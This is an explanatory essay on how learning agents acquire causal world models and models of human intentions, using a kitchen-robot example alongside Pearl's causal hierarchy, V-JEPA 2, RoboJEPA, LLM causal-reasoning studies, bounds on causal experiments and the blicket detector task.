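# How learning agents acquire causal models and models of human intentions from interaction

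## The agent, its experience and the two models it has to build

A system learns from interaction when it acts on its surroundings, observes what follows, and adjusts its later behaviour. Infants and animals learn this way, as do some computer programs and robots. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies such programs and robots. In the more familiar kind of machine learning, a program studies a fixed collection of examples that people have labelled with the right answers. A system that learns from interaction isn't given the right answers, so it has to try actions to find out which ones work, and its choices determine which data it collects.

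Such a system can learn two things that are hard to learn by watching alone: what its actions cause and, when people are nearby, what those people are trying to do. Work on the first draws on causal inference, a field that owes much of its present mathematics to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Work on the second draws on psychology, particularly research on how people infer intentions from each other's behaviour. The two problems can be hard to separate even in an ordinary scene with a household robot, a person who sometimes wants tea, and a light switch.

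### Agent, environment and experience

An agent is a system that observes an environment, chooses actions, and does well or badly depending on the results. The agent in this scene is a small robot with a camera, which can work the light switch and fetch milk from the fridge. Its environment is the kitchen, everything in it, and the resident who comes and goes. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. The policy could be "When the resident comes in before eight, fetch the milk", or it could be a large neural network that turns camera images into movements.

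After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it aims for the largest total over the long run. An action with a poor immediate reward can therefore be the right one if it leads to better rewards later. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) measures how far a policy falls short by its regret, which is the average score of the best possible policy minus the average score of the policy being measured.

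A designer might set the robot's reward at +1 for milk that the resident wants, −1 for milk that she has to put back, and 0 for staying put. But no sensor in the room measures whether she wanted the milk.

The agent learns from its experience, which reinforcement learning researchers Richard Sutton and David Silver define as "data that is generated by the agent interacting with its environment" (VentureBeat, *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*). By this definition, a video of somebody else's kitchen is data but not the robot's experience, because the robot chose none of the actions in it.

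Real experience comes from the actual environment, and it is scarce. If the resident comes in ten times a day, a hundred visits take ten days. Simulated experience comes from a simulator or from a predictor the agent has learned, and a computer can produce a hundred thousand visits overnight. But simulated visits repeat any errors in the simulator or predictor. A robot that practises in a simulated kitchen where milk never runs out will learn to go for milk even when the real kitchen has none.

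The learned predictor is a world model. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works that has not yet been peer reviewed, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe its core as predicting the environment's next state from the present state and an action. They also complain that people use the term to mean different things. Computer vision researchers may judge a world model by how realistic its generated video looks, while reinforcement learning researchers judge it by whether an agent that uses it does its task better. A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, as in the light switch example.

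### Seeing, doing and imagining

Suppose the resident makes tea on 30% of her visits. She switches on the light over the counter on 90% of the visits when she makes tea and on 10% of the others. Steam rises whenever she makes tea and never otherwise. The robot's camera picks up the light and the steam, but the kettle is out of view.

Out of 100 visits, then, 30 are tea visits, and the light is on in 27 of them. Of the other 70, the light is on in 7. The robot sees the light on 34 times, and steam on 27 of those occasions, so the probability of steam given that the light is on is

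P(steam | light on) = 27/34 ≈ 0.79.

With the light off, there is steam on 3 of 66 visits, or about 0.05. A predictor that has learned these numbers has learned something true, and no predictor could forecast steam from the light more accurately.

Now let the robot switch the light on itself, on visits that it picks at random, as soon as the resident walks in. Steam follows on 30% of those visits, exactly as often as she makes tea. Setting a variable from outside, instead of watching it take its value, is an intervention, and the notation for it is Pearl's do-operator:

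P(steam | do(light on)) = 0.30.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the exact definition. They describe a system by a structural causal model, which has background variables with given probabilities and, for every other variable, a function that assigns it a value. For the kitchen three lines are enough:

- wish ← tea, with probability 0.30
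- light ← on if she wants tea and off if she does not, except that on one visit in ten it comes out the other way round
- steam ← yes if she wants tea

An intervention do(light on) replaces the second line with "light ← on" and leaves the others unchanged. The light no longer depends on her wish, so it no longer gives any information about the steam. Their smallest example works the same way. Someone rolls two dice and announces only the sum. If the sum is 2, the difference between the dice is certainly 0. But if the announcer decides to say "2" whatever the dice show, the chance that the difference is 0 stays at 1/6.

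Watching alone could not have revealed this. A second kitchen could produce the same observations without the resident's wishes playing any part. Its kettle would share a circuit with the light, so that switching on the light started the kettle 79% of the time, and the kettle would boil 5% of the time with the light off. The counts of light and steam would be the same in both kitchens, whether after a hundred visits or a million. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all causal models, data from one level of question do not determine the answers at the next level.

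A few actions work much better. The two kitchens start with even odds. Each time the robot turns on the light and no steam follows, the odds shift toward the first kitchen by a factor of 3.4 (0.70 against 0.21). Each time steam does follow, they shift back by a factor of about 2.6. After six flips of the switch, two of them followed by steam, the odds favor the first kitchen by roughly 19 to 1. This works only because the robot chose its visits at random. If it had turned on the light whenever it heard the tea tin open, its action would have depended on her wish, and the 0.30 probability of steam in the first kitchen would have risen back toward 1.

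One more kind of question, the counterfactual, asks what would have happened in a particular past event if the action had been different and all else the same. On one visit, the light was on and steam rose. Would steam have risen if the light had been off? In the first kitchen it certainly would have, because the steam shows that she wanted tea that time. The probability of steam with the light off therefore has three different values, depending on which kind of question is asked.

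| The question | In the kitchen | Probability of steam | What the answer takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is likely? | The resident leaves the light off. | 0.05 | Watching |
| What happens if I do this? | The robot keeps the light off. | 0.30 | Acting, on visits picked at random |
| What would have happened then? | The light was on and steam rose; suppose it had been off. | 1 | A model of how the steam comes about |

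The three layers are called seeing, doing and imagining for short. A two-page note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, gives everyday examples. Sales records can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, which is seeing. They do not show what would happen if the shop doubled the price, which is a question about doing, because customers would then behave differently from those in the records. Imagining means asking counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened to patients who received a drug if they had not received it. No trial can rerun the same patients without the drug, so counterfactuals need assumptions that experiments alone do not supply. Anyone who has to judge an agent after the fact still needs counterfactuals. The note gives the example of civil courts, where a defendant counts as the cause of an injury if it would probably not have happened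 but for the defendant's actions.

The difference between seeing and doing makes a useless action look useful in the kitchen example, but it can also make a harmful action look good. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which 74% of the patients who take a certain drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. But if everyone got the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody got it. The drug looks good because doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. Resistant patients survive on the drug, and everyone else who takes it dies. The counterfactuals support the doctors' choices. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, only about 2% would have lived with it, and of those who went without it and lived, about 89% would have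 died on it.

Bareinboim and colleagues place ordinary pattern-learning from data at the "seeing" level of this scale and reinforcement learning at the "doing" level. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) has a more recent version of the same table, which lists multi-armed bandits at the second level instead. These are the simplest reinforcement learning problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks among a few options and gets an immediate payoff each time. In either version, an agent that chooses its own actions collects data about doing. It loses that advantage when it learns from a log of what other people did, since they may have acted for reasons that the log doesn't contain.

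World models have the same problem. Chu and colleagues want more from a world model than good forecasts. One of their tests is "intervention sensitivity", which requires that changing the action fed into the model should change the predicted future in a stable and sensible direction. It is a good test, but a model can respond to actions and still be wrong. A model trained only on recordings of the resident's visits would respond strongly to the switch, raising its forecast of steam from 0.05 to 0.79 every time. Only flipping the real switch would reveal the error.

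### The person as a hidden cause

In both examples, somebody's choice misled the observer. The doctors chose whom to treat, and the resident chose to make tea and turned on the light mostly for that reason. Her intention is the common cause of the light and the steam, and the robot cannot see it.

The 0.79 is the correct probability that she wants tea when she puts the light on herself, although it is badly wrong as a forecast of what the switch does. With the rewards from before, fetching milk is then worth 0.79 − 0.21 = +0.58 on average (0.59 without rounding), so the robot should go. If the robot puts the light on, the probability that she wants tea is still only 0.30, and fetching milk is worth 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. A policy of fetching milk whenever the light is on, regardless of who pressed the switch, therefore has a regret of 0.40 on every visit where the robot pressed it, because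 staying put would have scored 0. So the robot needs the causal model to infer her wishes correctly, and it needs some idea of her wishes to get the causal model right.

The two kinds of variable differ in whether the robot can set them. It can set the light, but it cannot set her wish and see whether steam follows. To learn about her wish, it can only watch her, change her circumstances, or ask.

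An intention model has to include at least a person's goals, her beliefs, and the effort, time or unpleasantness involved in each way of getting what she wants. Beliefs matter because people act on what they think is true. If she goes to an empty fridge for milk, she presumably thinks there is some in it. Effort matters because it can affect her choices too. If she drinks instant coffee on a morning when the teapot is dirty, her choice is better evidence that she dislikes washing up than that she prefers coffee to tea.

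In a kitchen where nothing ever changes, a good record of her movements would be enough to predict them. It would contain the 0.79, and an intention model could not improve on it. But if the kettle breaks, the record still predicts that she will walk to the counter and switch it on, as she always has. A model that represents her as wanting hot water, and includes what else in the kitchen heats water, predicts that she will take a saucepan, even though she has never done so before. For Richens and Everitt, a mark of agents in general, including humans, is that they choose actions to reach some outcome and would act differently if they knew that the consequences of their actions had changed. Their example is a firm that changes its prices when supply and demand shift.

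The model has to include beliefs because of the words "if they knew". If nobody has told her about the kettle, she will go to it, and a model with only her goal and the true state of the kitchen would get her next move wrong. The model also has to include the effort each action takes, since she may settle for juice if the saucepan is at the back of a low cupboard. Several combinations of goal, belief and effort will usually explain the same walk across the room, so the observer has to work out which are most likely, and her movements may not be enough to decide.

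People, unlike steam and kettles, also react to being modelled. Chu and colleagues distinguish the social world from the physical one partly because what people believe about a situation changes it. Suppose the resident notices that milk arrives whenever she puts on the light. She may start using the switch to order milk, for cereal as much as for tea, and then the agent can no longer infer from the light that she is making tea.

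### What "fast" and "slow" can mean

Whether an agent learns such things quickly depends on what one counts, and there are four things to count.

- The experience it used in training, before it ever reached this kitchen. This might be recordings of thousands of other kitchens, or years of simulated visits.
- The real actions it takes in the new situation. Six flips of the switch was a low figure, and it was low because only two explanations were in the running.
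- The human answers it uses. "Are you making tea?" lifts the 0.79 to near certainty at once, if she answers truthfully, but it costs her attention, and a robot that asks on every visit will not last long in the house.
- Computation: the processor time spent on simulating visits, comparing explanations and planning.

An agent can often use less of one of these by using more of another, so a claim that a method is fast means little unless we know how much of the other three it uses. Interaction efficiency, in the narrow sense, covers only the second and third. It measures how few real actions or human answers a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

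*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a well-known attempt to measure this. It is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the aim. The foundation names data, time, compute and risk as resources an intelligent system might use sparingly. It makes what it calls an "opinionated decision" to combine them into one number, the count of actions a player needs when first playing a new game. To score a level, the benchmark divides the human count by the agent's count and squares the result, up to a cap, so an agent that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%.

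Fewer actions mean less data and less exposure to danger, as the foundation argues, but not necessarily less computation, because reasoning does not count as an action and an agent can reason for as long as it likes between moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) shows how much computation can matter. Banwait's agent, limited to one graphics processor and nine hours for the whole test, scored 16.53 out of 100 on games that the organisers keep hidden. The paper also lists systems with no limit on computation, most of them with reported scores between 95 and 100. Part of that gap has other causes, because the unlimited systems use different and mostly stronger models, played the public games, and were scored by their own developers.

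The count also leaves out experience from training. The foundation believes that this spoiled its two earlier benchmarks, which were sets of coloured-grid puzzles. It thinks developers' models had probably seen so many similar puzzles in training, by accident or design, that they had little left to work out during the test. Its evidence includes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In its reasoning, the model translated the numbers in a puzzle into the benchmark's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code.

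## Starting from nothing, from built-in assumptions, or from text and video

An agent's prior is everything it assumes or has learned before it first acts in a new place. The designer has to choose the prior before anything else, and it largely determines how many real actions the agent will need later. The kitchen robot needed only about six flips of the switch because its prior included just two explanations for the light and the steam, which it treated as equally likely.

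Suppose instead that the robot has read a great deal about kitchens and starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the light switch does not start the kettle. In an ordinary kitchen, it now has the same confidence without touching the switch. In the kitchen with the shared circuit, it starts out wrong and needs about eleven flips on average to reach 19 to 1 the other way. If it starts at 999 to 1 against the shared circuit, it needs about nineteen. The number of flips needed to correct a wrong prior grows only with the logarithm of the odds, so the robot can recover from a fairly bad one. But if the programmer left the shared circuit off the list of possibilities, its prior is zero, and no number of flips will lead the robot to conclude that the switch starts the kettle.

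Disagreements about priors are therefore mostly about where a good prior comes from and whether the agent can still abandon it.

### Learning from scratch by acting

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Sutton had already argued against relying on built-in human insight in a 2019 essay on what he called the bitter lesson. *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, published by The Decoder, summarizes his argument that people keep building their own intuitions into algorithms, but systems with little built-in knowledge and massive computing power tend to beat those algorithms in the end.

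Silver and Sutton also argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things, but most of the good data that could improve a strong agent has been used up or soon will be, and existing text doesn't contain theorems that nobody has discovered. They object to the usual way of training language models, in which experts rate answers without seeing what the answers lead to, because the agent can't learn a better strategy if the expert doesn't appreciate it. They would rather base feedback on results, such as how a cake tastes to someone who bakes and eats it, than on an expert's rating of the recipe.

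Their argument about inherited mistakes bears most directly on causal models. An agent that learned to reason from the experts of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that learned from the experts of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by making hypotheses and running experiments. An agent that only imitates cannot progress this way.

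Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker can check each proof exactly and with little computation. An agent learning in a kitchen has no such check, and at ten visits a day, a hundred million visits would take about 27,000 years.

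Silver and Sutton acknowledge this gap. They note that reinforcement learning's earlier successes, in Go, chess and video games, came in simulators with a clear reward, and that those agents never moved on to open-ended problems in the real world. They answer that the world is full of signals that could serve as rewards, such as heart rate or exam results, and that an agent can plan with a world model that it keeps correcting. They also don't ask for an agent that starts from nothing. AlphaProof started with human proofs, and they expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of learning by the agent itself.

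In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised in January 2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch. As he defines it in *Two subsystems*, this category includes any machine learning algorithm that starts from random settings and any memory that starts out empty. He calls the rest of the brain, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem, which contains what evolution fixed in advance. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly describes the cortex as a learning machine that could learn to drive a car as easily as to produce language.

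A baby that learns "from scratch" still has innate drives. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes treats these drives as the brain's reward function, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. He argues that all human desires, including compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from this function. His example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games without being told the rules. If its reward were always zero, it would play random moves forever. On this view, evolution supplied the goals and the learning method, and experience supplied the knowledge of what causes what. Byrnes worries about the goals because he thinks nobody yet knows what reward function would make a brain-like AI care whether people live or die.

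Byrnes lists the people who disagree with him, in what he calls a caricature. The list includes most evolutionary psychologists (including Steven Pinker), the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, and people who compare evolution to pretraining, which would mean the cortex starts life with useful settings.

Some of the best evidence for this side comes from newborn animals. In *Intuitive Physical Reasoning about Occluded Objects by Inexperienced Chicks*, Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) let newly hatched chicks become attached to an object, then hid it without letting them see where it went. The chicks preferred to search behind whichever of two screens was big enough to hide it, although they had been raised without seeing one object hide another. Byrnes's division is compatible with this result if the ability sits in the brainstem. But then the small innate part contains some knowledge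 about objects as well as goals, and its share of brain tissue is a poor measure of how much it contributes.

Even if Byrnes is right, learning from scratch isn't necessarily quick. The brain he describes takes years to mature. An adult who finds the milk in an unfamiliar kitchen within a minute is drawing on decades of experience with other kitchens.

### Building in objects and agents

Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman (2017), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, argue that a machine should start with some of that knowledge. They call it "start-up software", mainly a rough physics of objects and a rough psychology of other agents. Their best-known example is the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DQN, a neural network that learned from the screen and the score alone, played for about 924 hours but scored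 less than a tenth of what a professional games tester did after two hours of practice. Later versions of the network came close to the human score, but they played for about as many hours as DQN.

They also point out that a person who has learned Frostbite can immediately replan for a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by as little as possible, using the same understanding of the game. DQN would need retraining because it learned which moves earn points without learning what those moves do.

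One proposal for what the start-up software should contain comes from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. In *Core Knowledge* (2007), she and Katherine Kinzler propose that people are born with a few separate systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. The object system assumes that things hold together, move along continuous paths and affect each other only on contact. The agent system assumes that agents have goals and pursue them efficiently. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with infants.

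An agent with these assumptions has much less to learn. It doesn't need to test whether a cup still exists behind the cereal box, or whether the table moves when somebody sings. It can also assume that the resident has a goal when she walks to the fridge, which rules out most interpretations of her movements.

The assumptions are also sometimes wrong. Milk and steam do not hold together. A wall switch turns on a lamp three metres away without touching it, so a robot that applied the contact rule strictly would give the true explanation zero probability. Built-in assumptions are safest as strong expectations that evidence can overturn. Lake and colleagues work in a tradition that treats prior knowledge this way, as probabilities.

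One serious objection is that the Frostbite comparison sets a network that began with random settings against an adult who had spent a lifetime with ice, jumping and video games. It shows that prior knowledge helps, but not that anyone has to build it in. Lake and colleagues more or less accept this, since they allow that the start-up software could come from early learning rather than being innate. The other serious objection is Sutton's. A designer who writes down the rules of objects by hand will leave things out, and a larger system that learned its own rules may outperform the hand-designed one. So it is worth asking how much of the start-up software a machine can learn from material that already exists in bulk.

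### What a language model has read about causes

Although text is passive data, its sentences about causes often report interventions that other people made. Records of light and steam can't show whether the switch starts the kettle, but a book can explain how kettles work because its author has used one or learned from people who had. A model can therefore learn causal relationships from text that it could never learn from a table of observations, provided that somebody did the experiment and wrote it down.

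Kiciman, Ness and colleagues, in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, tested how much of this GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had learned. In one task, the model is given the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and has to say which causes the other. Their best method was right 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method. The earlier methods used measurements of the variables, while the language model used only their names. They also report 92% accuracy on a test of counterfactual questions, 20 points above the previous best, and 86% on deciding which events caused an outcome.

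The models may have remembered these answers rather than worked them out, and Kiciman and colleagues acknowledge that this threatens the validity of the tests. The pairs come from a public benchmark, and in a separate check GPT-4 could fill in a large part of the benchmark's table from memory.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue this point in *Causal Parrots*, starting from the structural causal models used in the kitchen example. A model that learns from text learns which sentences go together, and some of those sentences state causal facts. It can therefore answer correctly about altitude and temperature by reproducing a pattern in the text, much as a parrot can repeat a true sentence. They conjecture that language models do well on causal questions when the training text contained the answer, but have no mechanism for deriving it otherwise.

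One way to test this is to replace meaningful names with abstract variables, as Jin and colleagues (2024) did in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* A typical item states that A and B each correlate with C, that A and B are independent of each other, and that there are no other variables. The model has to judge whether A causes C. Both A and B do, but a model can't work this out from general knowledge. The 17 models they tested scored close to chance. Extra training on such problems helped, but most of the gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the questions or renamed the variables.

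Another way is to use events the model can't have read about. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi and colleagues (2024) wrote causal questions from texts published after the models' training data ended. All the models did clearly worse on these questions than on older benchmarks.

These results support the parrot reading for GPT-4 and its contemporaries. They are weak evidence about current systems, many of which have had long training in step-by-step reasoning, and the tests would need to be rerun on those. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write in *World Models* that language models lack a grounded understanding of the physical world and have limited capacity for causal reasoning. This is also weak evidence about current systems, because their examples are GPT-4 and o1, and they offer the claim as background to a survey, without a new test.

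For somebody building the kitchen robot, the distinction between recalling and reasoning matters less than it seems to at first. Recall is enough to supply the odds of 19 to 1, and it costs no flips at all. It stops helping with whatever nobody has written about, such as the wiring in this house or what this resident drinks after lunch. There the robot has to act, or ask, and then reason correctly from what it finds, which is the ability that the tests with abstract variables measure. (Whether language models can read people's goals is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

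### A million hours of watching and 62 hours of doing

Video supplies a different prior. Text rarely mentions how far a cup can tip before it falls, because people already know, but video often shows it. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested how much a robot could do if it learned almost entirely by watching. They trained the system in two stages.

In the first stage, the system trained on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about anyone's actions. Patches of each clip were hidden, and the network had to predict a summary of them rather than their pixels. One part of the network, the encoder, turns video into lists of numbers that summarise its content. A second part, the predictor, uses the summary of the visible patches to predict the summary of the hidden ones. The error is the total absolute difference between this prediction and the summary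 that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the full clip. Without the copy, the network could get a perfect score by giving every clip the same summary.

Predicting summaries lets the network ignore unpredictable details. Assran and colleagues give the example of ignoring the exact position of each blade of grass in a field while still predicting the path of a moving object.

After this stage the system could guess what was missing from a scene, but Assran and colleagues note that its predictions did not directly account for the causal effect of an agent's actions. In the second stage they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people had steered by remote control. The recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for the task or for success. Four times a second, the predictor received the current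 summary, the position of the gripper and the action, and had to predict the next summary. The action was a list of seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position, its angle and how far it was open.

The system had more than 16,000 hours of video for every hour of recorded movement. But 62 hours at four steps a second still gives up to about 890,000 recorded movements, far more than six.

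To use the model, a person shows the robot a photograph of the goal, such as the cup in the gripper. The planner then looks for the action a that minimises

| predicted summary after a − summary of the goal photograph |

and it does so by trying 800 random actions in the model, keeping the best ones, sampling again near those, and repeating this ten times. The robot carries out the chosen action, takes a new picture and plans again. Each action takes 16 seconds to plan. Cosmos, a model that predicts video in detail, needed four minutes on the same graphics processor and tried only 80 actions per round. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) gives this as a 15-fold advantage, but per action tried it is about 150-fold.

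Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, an imitation-learning model trained on over a million robot recordings and then on the full dataset that the 62 hours came from.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
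| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The advantage over Octo is large in most rows, but with only 20 trials, a 65% success rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. In the pick-and-place tasks, a person also gave the robot two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. A robot that drops the box in a third of its attempts is not yet reliable enough for use in a kitchen.

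Later work improved both stages. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) trains the first stage on errors for visible patches as well as hidden ones, which gives the summaries finer spatial detail. With this and other changes, the success rate in grasping rose by 20 points over V-JEPA 2-AC.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, kept that encoder and scaled up the second stage. They used 6,692 hours of recordings with actions, 108 times the earlier 62 hours, from 12 kinds of robot and partly from simulation. They also made the task harder by giving the robot a single photograph of the final state and no intermediate ones. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts on a real arm. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table above, because the tasks and the help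 given to the robot differ. Two models that follow written instructions did better at pick-and-place (40% and 53%) but much worse at grasping and lifting.

RoboJEPA is also a fair test of Sutton's side of the argument about built-in structure. Zholus and colleagues built in no notion of an object. Apart from positions in space and time and labels for the camera and the robot, the network gets a flat sequence of numbers. It still learned to handle objects. In simulation, models learned to steer the arm with about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, and to move while holding something with about three times that. Getting around an obstacle took between 10 and 100 times as much as steering. Pushing an object towards a target came last, and no model managed it below roughly 10²² operations. Learning what an action does to other things therefore took about a hundred times as much computation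 as learning what it does to the robot's own arm. Start-up software about objects might save a good part of that computation, though nobody has shown it at this scale.

RoboJEPA's prediction errors are already close to the floor that its developers estimate for the data they have. More computing power therefore won't be enough for the next step, and they expect further progress to need more, and more varied, interaction data. Some of that data has to come from the robot's own actions. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, has to infer from the camera picture which way the arm will go when the command is "left". The robot's base is often out of view, and then the picture doesn't contain the answer. Assran and colleagues dealt with this by moving the camera by hand until they found a position that worked. The robot could have found the direction itself by moving its arm a few centimetres to the left and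 observing the result.

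## Choosing actions that reveal cause and effect

A robot that moves its arm slightly and observes the result has run a small experiment. It learns little about causes from many of its other actions, because whatever prompted them also affects the results. To learn a causal model efficiently, an agent has to recognise which of its actions count as experiments and choose the ones that rule out the most candidate models.

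### When an action counts as an experiment

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) gives three requirements for an action that reveals cause and effect. The action must come from outside the system under study, it must change the variable that the agent wants to test, and it must not affect the outcome by any other route. The third requirement fails if the robot's elbow catches the kettle's button each time it reaches for the light switch. Steam then follows every press of the switch, although the light does not cause it.

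The first requirement is easy to break without noticing. If the robot presses the switch whenever it hears the tea tin, the resident's wish for tea causes both the press and the steam. In the 1930s, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested the standard remedy, which is to pick the action by a random draw that doesn't depend on anything else.

An agent can choose its actions deliberately instead of at random, using everything it has learned so far, as long as its choice doesn't depend on the hidden causes of this particular outcome. Its choice can even depend on what it sees in the room, if it records what it saw and compares only visits that looked the same. An agent imitating the actions in someone else's log often can't do this.

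### How many experiments a causal model takes

A real kitchen has many more variables than a light and some steam. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, asked how many experiments it takes, in the worst case, to find all the causal relations among N variables. In each experiment, the experimenter randomises some variables and observes the rest. Randomising a variable cuts it off from its usual causes, so the experiment shows what the variable influences but not what influences it.

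Take two of the variables, the light and the radio. If the experimenter randomises only the light and the radio still varies with it, the light influences the radio. If the radio doesn't vary with it, either the two are unconnected or the radio influences the light. A run that randomises neither can show that a link exists, but often not which way it points. A run that randomises both shows nothing about the pair. So each pair needs two runs. Either one run randomises only the light and another only the radio, or one of these joins a run that leaves both alone. (With more variables around, the experimenter also has to adjust for the others, to separate direct links from links through a third variable.)

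If the experimenter can randomise only one variable at a time, N − 1 experiments are enough to find the causal structure among N variables, and no strategy needs fewer in the worst case. If the experimenter can randomise any number of variables at once, the number of experiments needed falls to log₂(N) + 1, rounded down. For eight variables, that is four experiments instead of seven.

The four experiments can be constructed by numbering the eight variables in binary, from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and the third every variable whose last digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, at least one experiment randomises exactly one of the two. But all three experiments randomise variable 111, so none of them can show what influences it. The fourth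 experiment randomises nothing, which allows those influences to be observed. With a thousand variables, this method takes 10 experiments, while randomising one variable at a time would take 999.

Often nobody can randomise half the variables at once. If the limit is k variables per experiment, with k below N/2, the worst case is

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) · log₂(k).

For 64 variables, with at most eight manipulated in each experiment, this gives 7 + 12 = 19 experiments, compared with 63 if only one variable is manipulated at a time and 7 if there is no limit.

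These results assume that no hidden cause affects two of the variables, that there is no feedback, that the sample isn't biased, and that the data show every dependence without error. Because of the last assumption, a single "experiment" here can require many actions. Suppose steam follows on 30% of visits with the light on and 20% with it off. The robot would need nearly 600 randomised visits to detect that difference by the usual statistical standards, which would take two months at ten visits a day. Eberhardt and colleagues say that their bounds ignore the statistics, and they suggest using them as a benchmark for practical strategies.

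The assumption that there are no hidden causes also fails in the kitchen, because the resident's wish is a hidden cause. A hidden cause can make two variables vary together when neither influences the other, so a run that randomises nothing no longer shows which pairs have a direct link. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that about 2·log₂(N) experiments would still be enough. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (2020) supports this only in part. About that many experiments reveal which variables influence which, directly or through others. But a learner that can't rule out hidden causes may need a number of experiments proportional to N to find the direct links, even when there are no hidden causes. Prior knowledge reduces the number of experiments needed here as well.

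### The blicket detector, worked by hand

Psychologists have a small test in which one action answers one question. In 2000, Alison Gopnik and David Sobel described a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it. The learner has to find out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs only one blicket to light up (the "any" rule) or all of them (the "all" rule).

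With four objects, A to D, there are 16 possible sets of blickets and two rules, which gives 32 hypotheses. An experimenter can tell only 27 of them apart, because the two rules predict the same results when only one object is a blicket, and the machine never comes on under either rule when there are no blickets.

Information gain measures how useful a test is. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, define it as the drop in entropy, the learner's uncertainty in bits, from before the result to after it. With 32 equally likely hypotheses the learner starts at 5 bits. It doesn't know the result in advance, so it averages the gain over the results it might see. The machine involves no chance, so this average is simply

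G = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of surviving hypotheses under which the machine comes on. G reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is one half. The best test is therefore the one whose result the learner is least able to predict.

| Objects in the first test | Hypotheses that predict "on" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9 of 32 (8 "any", 1 "all") | 0.86 bits |
| Two | 15 of 32 (12 "any", 3 "all") | 1.00 bits |
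| Three | 21 of 32 (14 "any", 7 "all") | 0.93 bits |
| Four | 30 of 32 (15 "any", 15 "all") | 0.34 bits |

Putting everything on the machine is a poor start, because it will almost certainly light up.

Now suppose that A and C are the blickets and the rule is "all". A learner that takes a test with the highest expected gain at every step might proceed like this:

| Test | Result | Hypotheses left |
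|---|---|---|
| A and B | off | 17 |
| A, C and D | on | 9 |
| A and C | on | 4 |
| C | off | 1 |

Four hypotheses remained before the last test. C could be the only blicket, under either the "any" or the "all" rule; C and D could be blickets under "any"; or A and C could be blickets under "all". Only the last hypothesis predicts that C alone will fail to activate the detector.

This learner takes four or five tests for every machine with two blickets, whichever rule the machine follows. It couldn't do much better in general, because there are 27 hypotheses and four yes-or-no results can separate at most 16. Looking one step ahead isn't guaranteed to give the shortest sequence of tests, so Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, built two model players for a three-object machine. One picks the best next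 test, and the other minimises the number of tests needed to finish.

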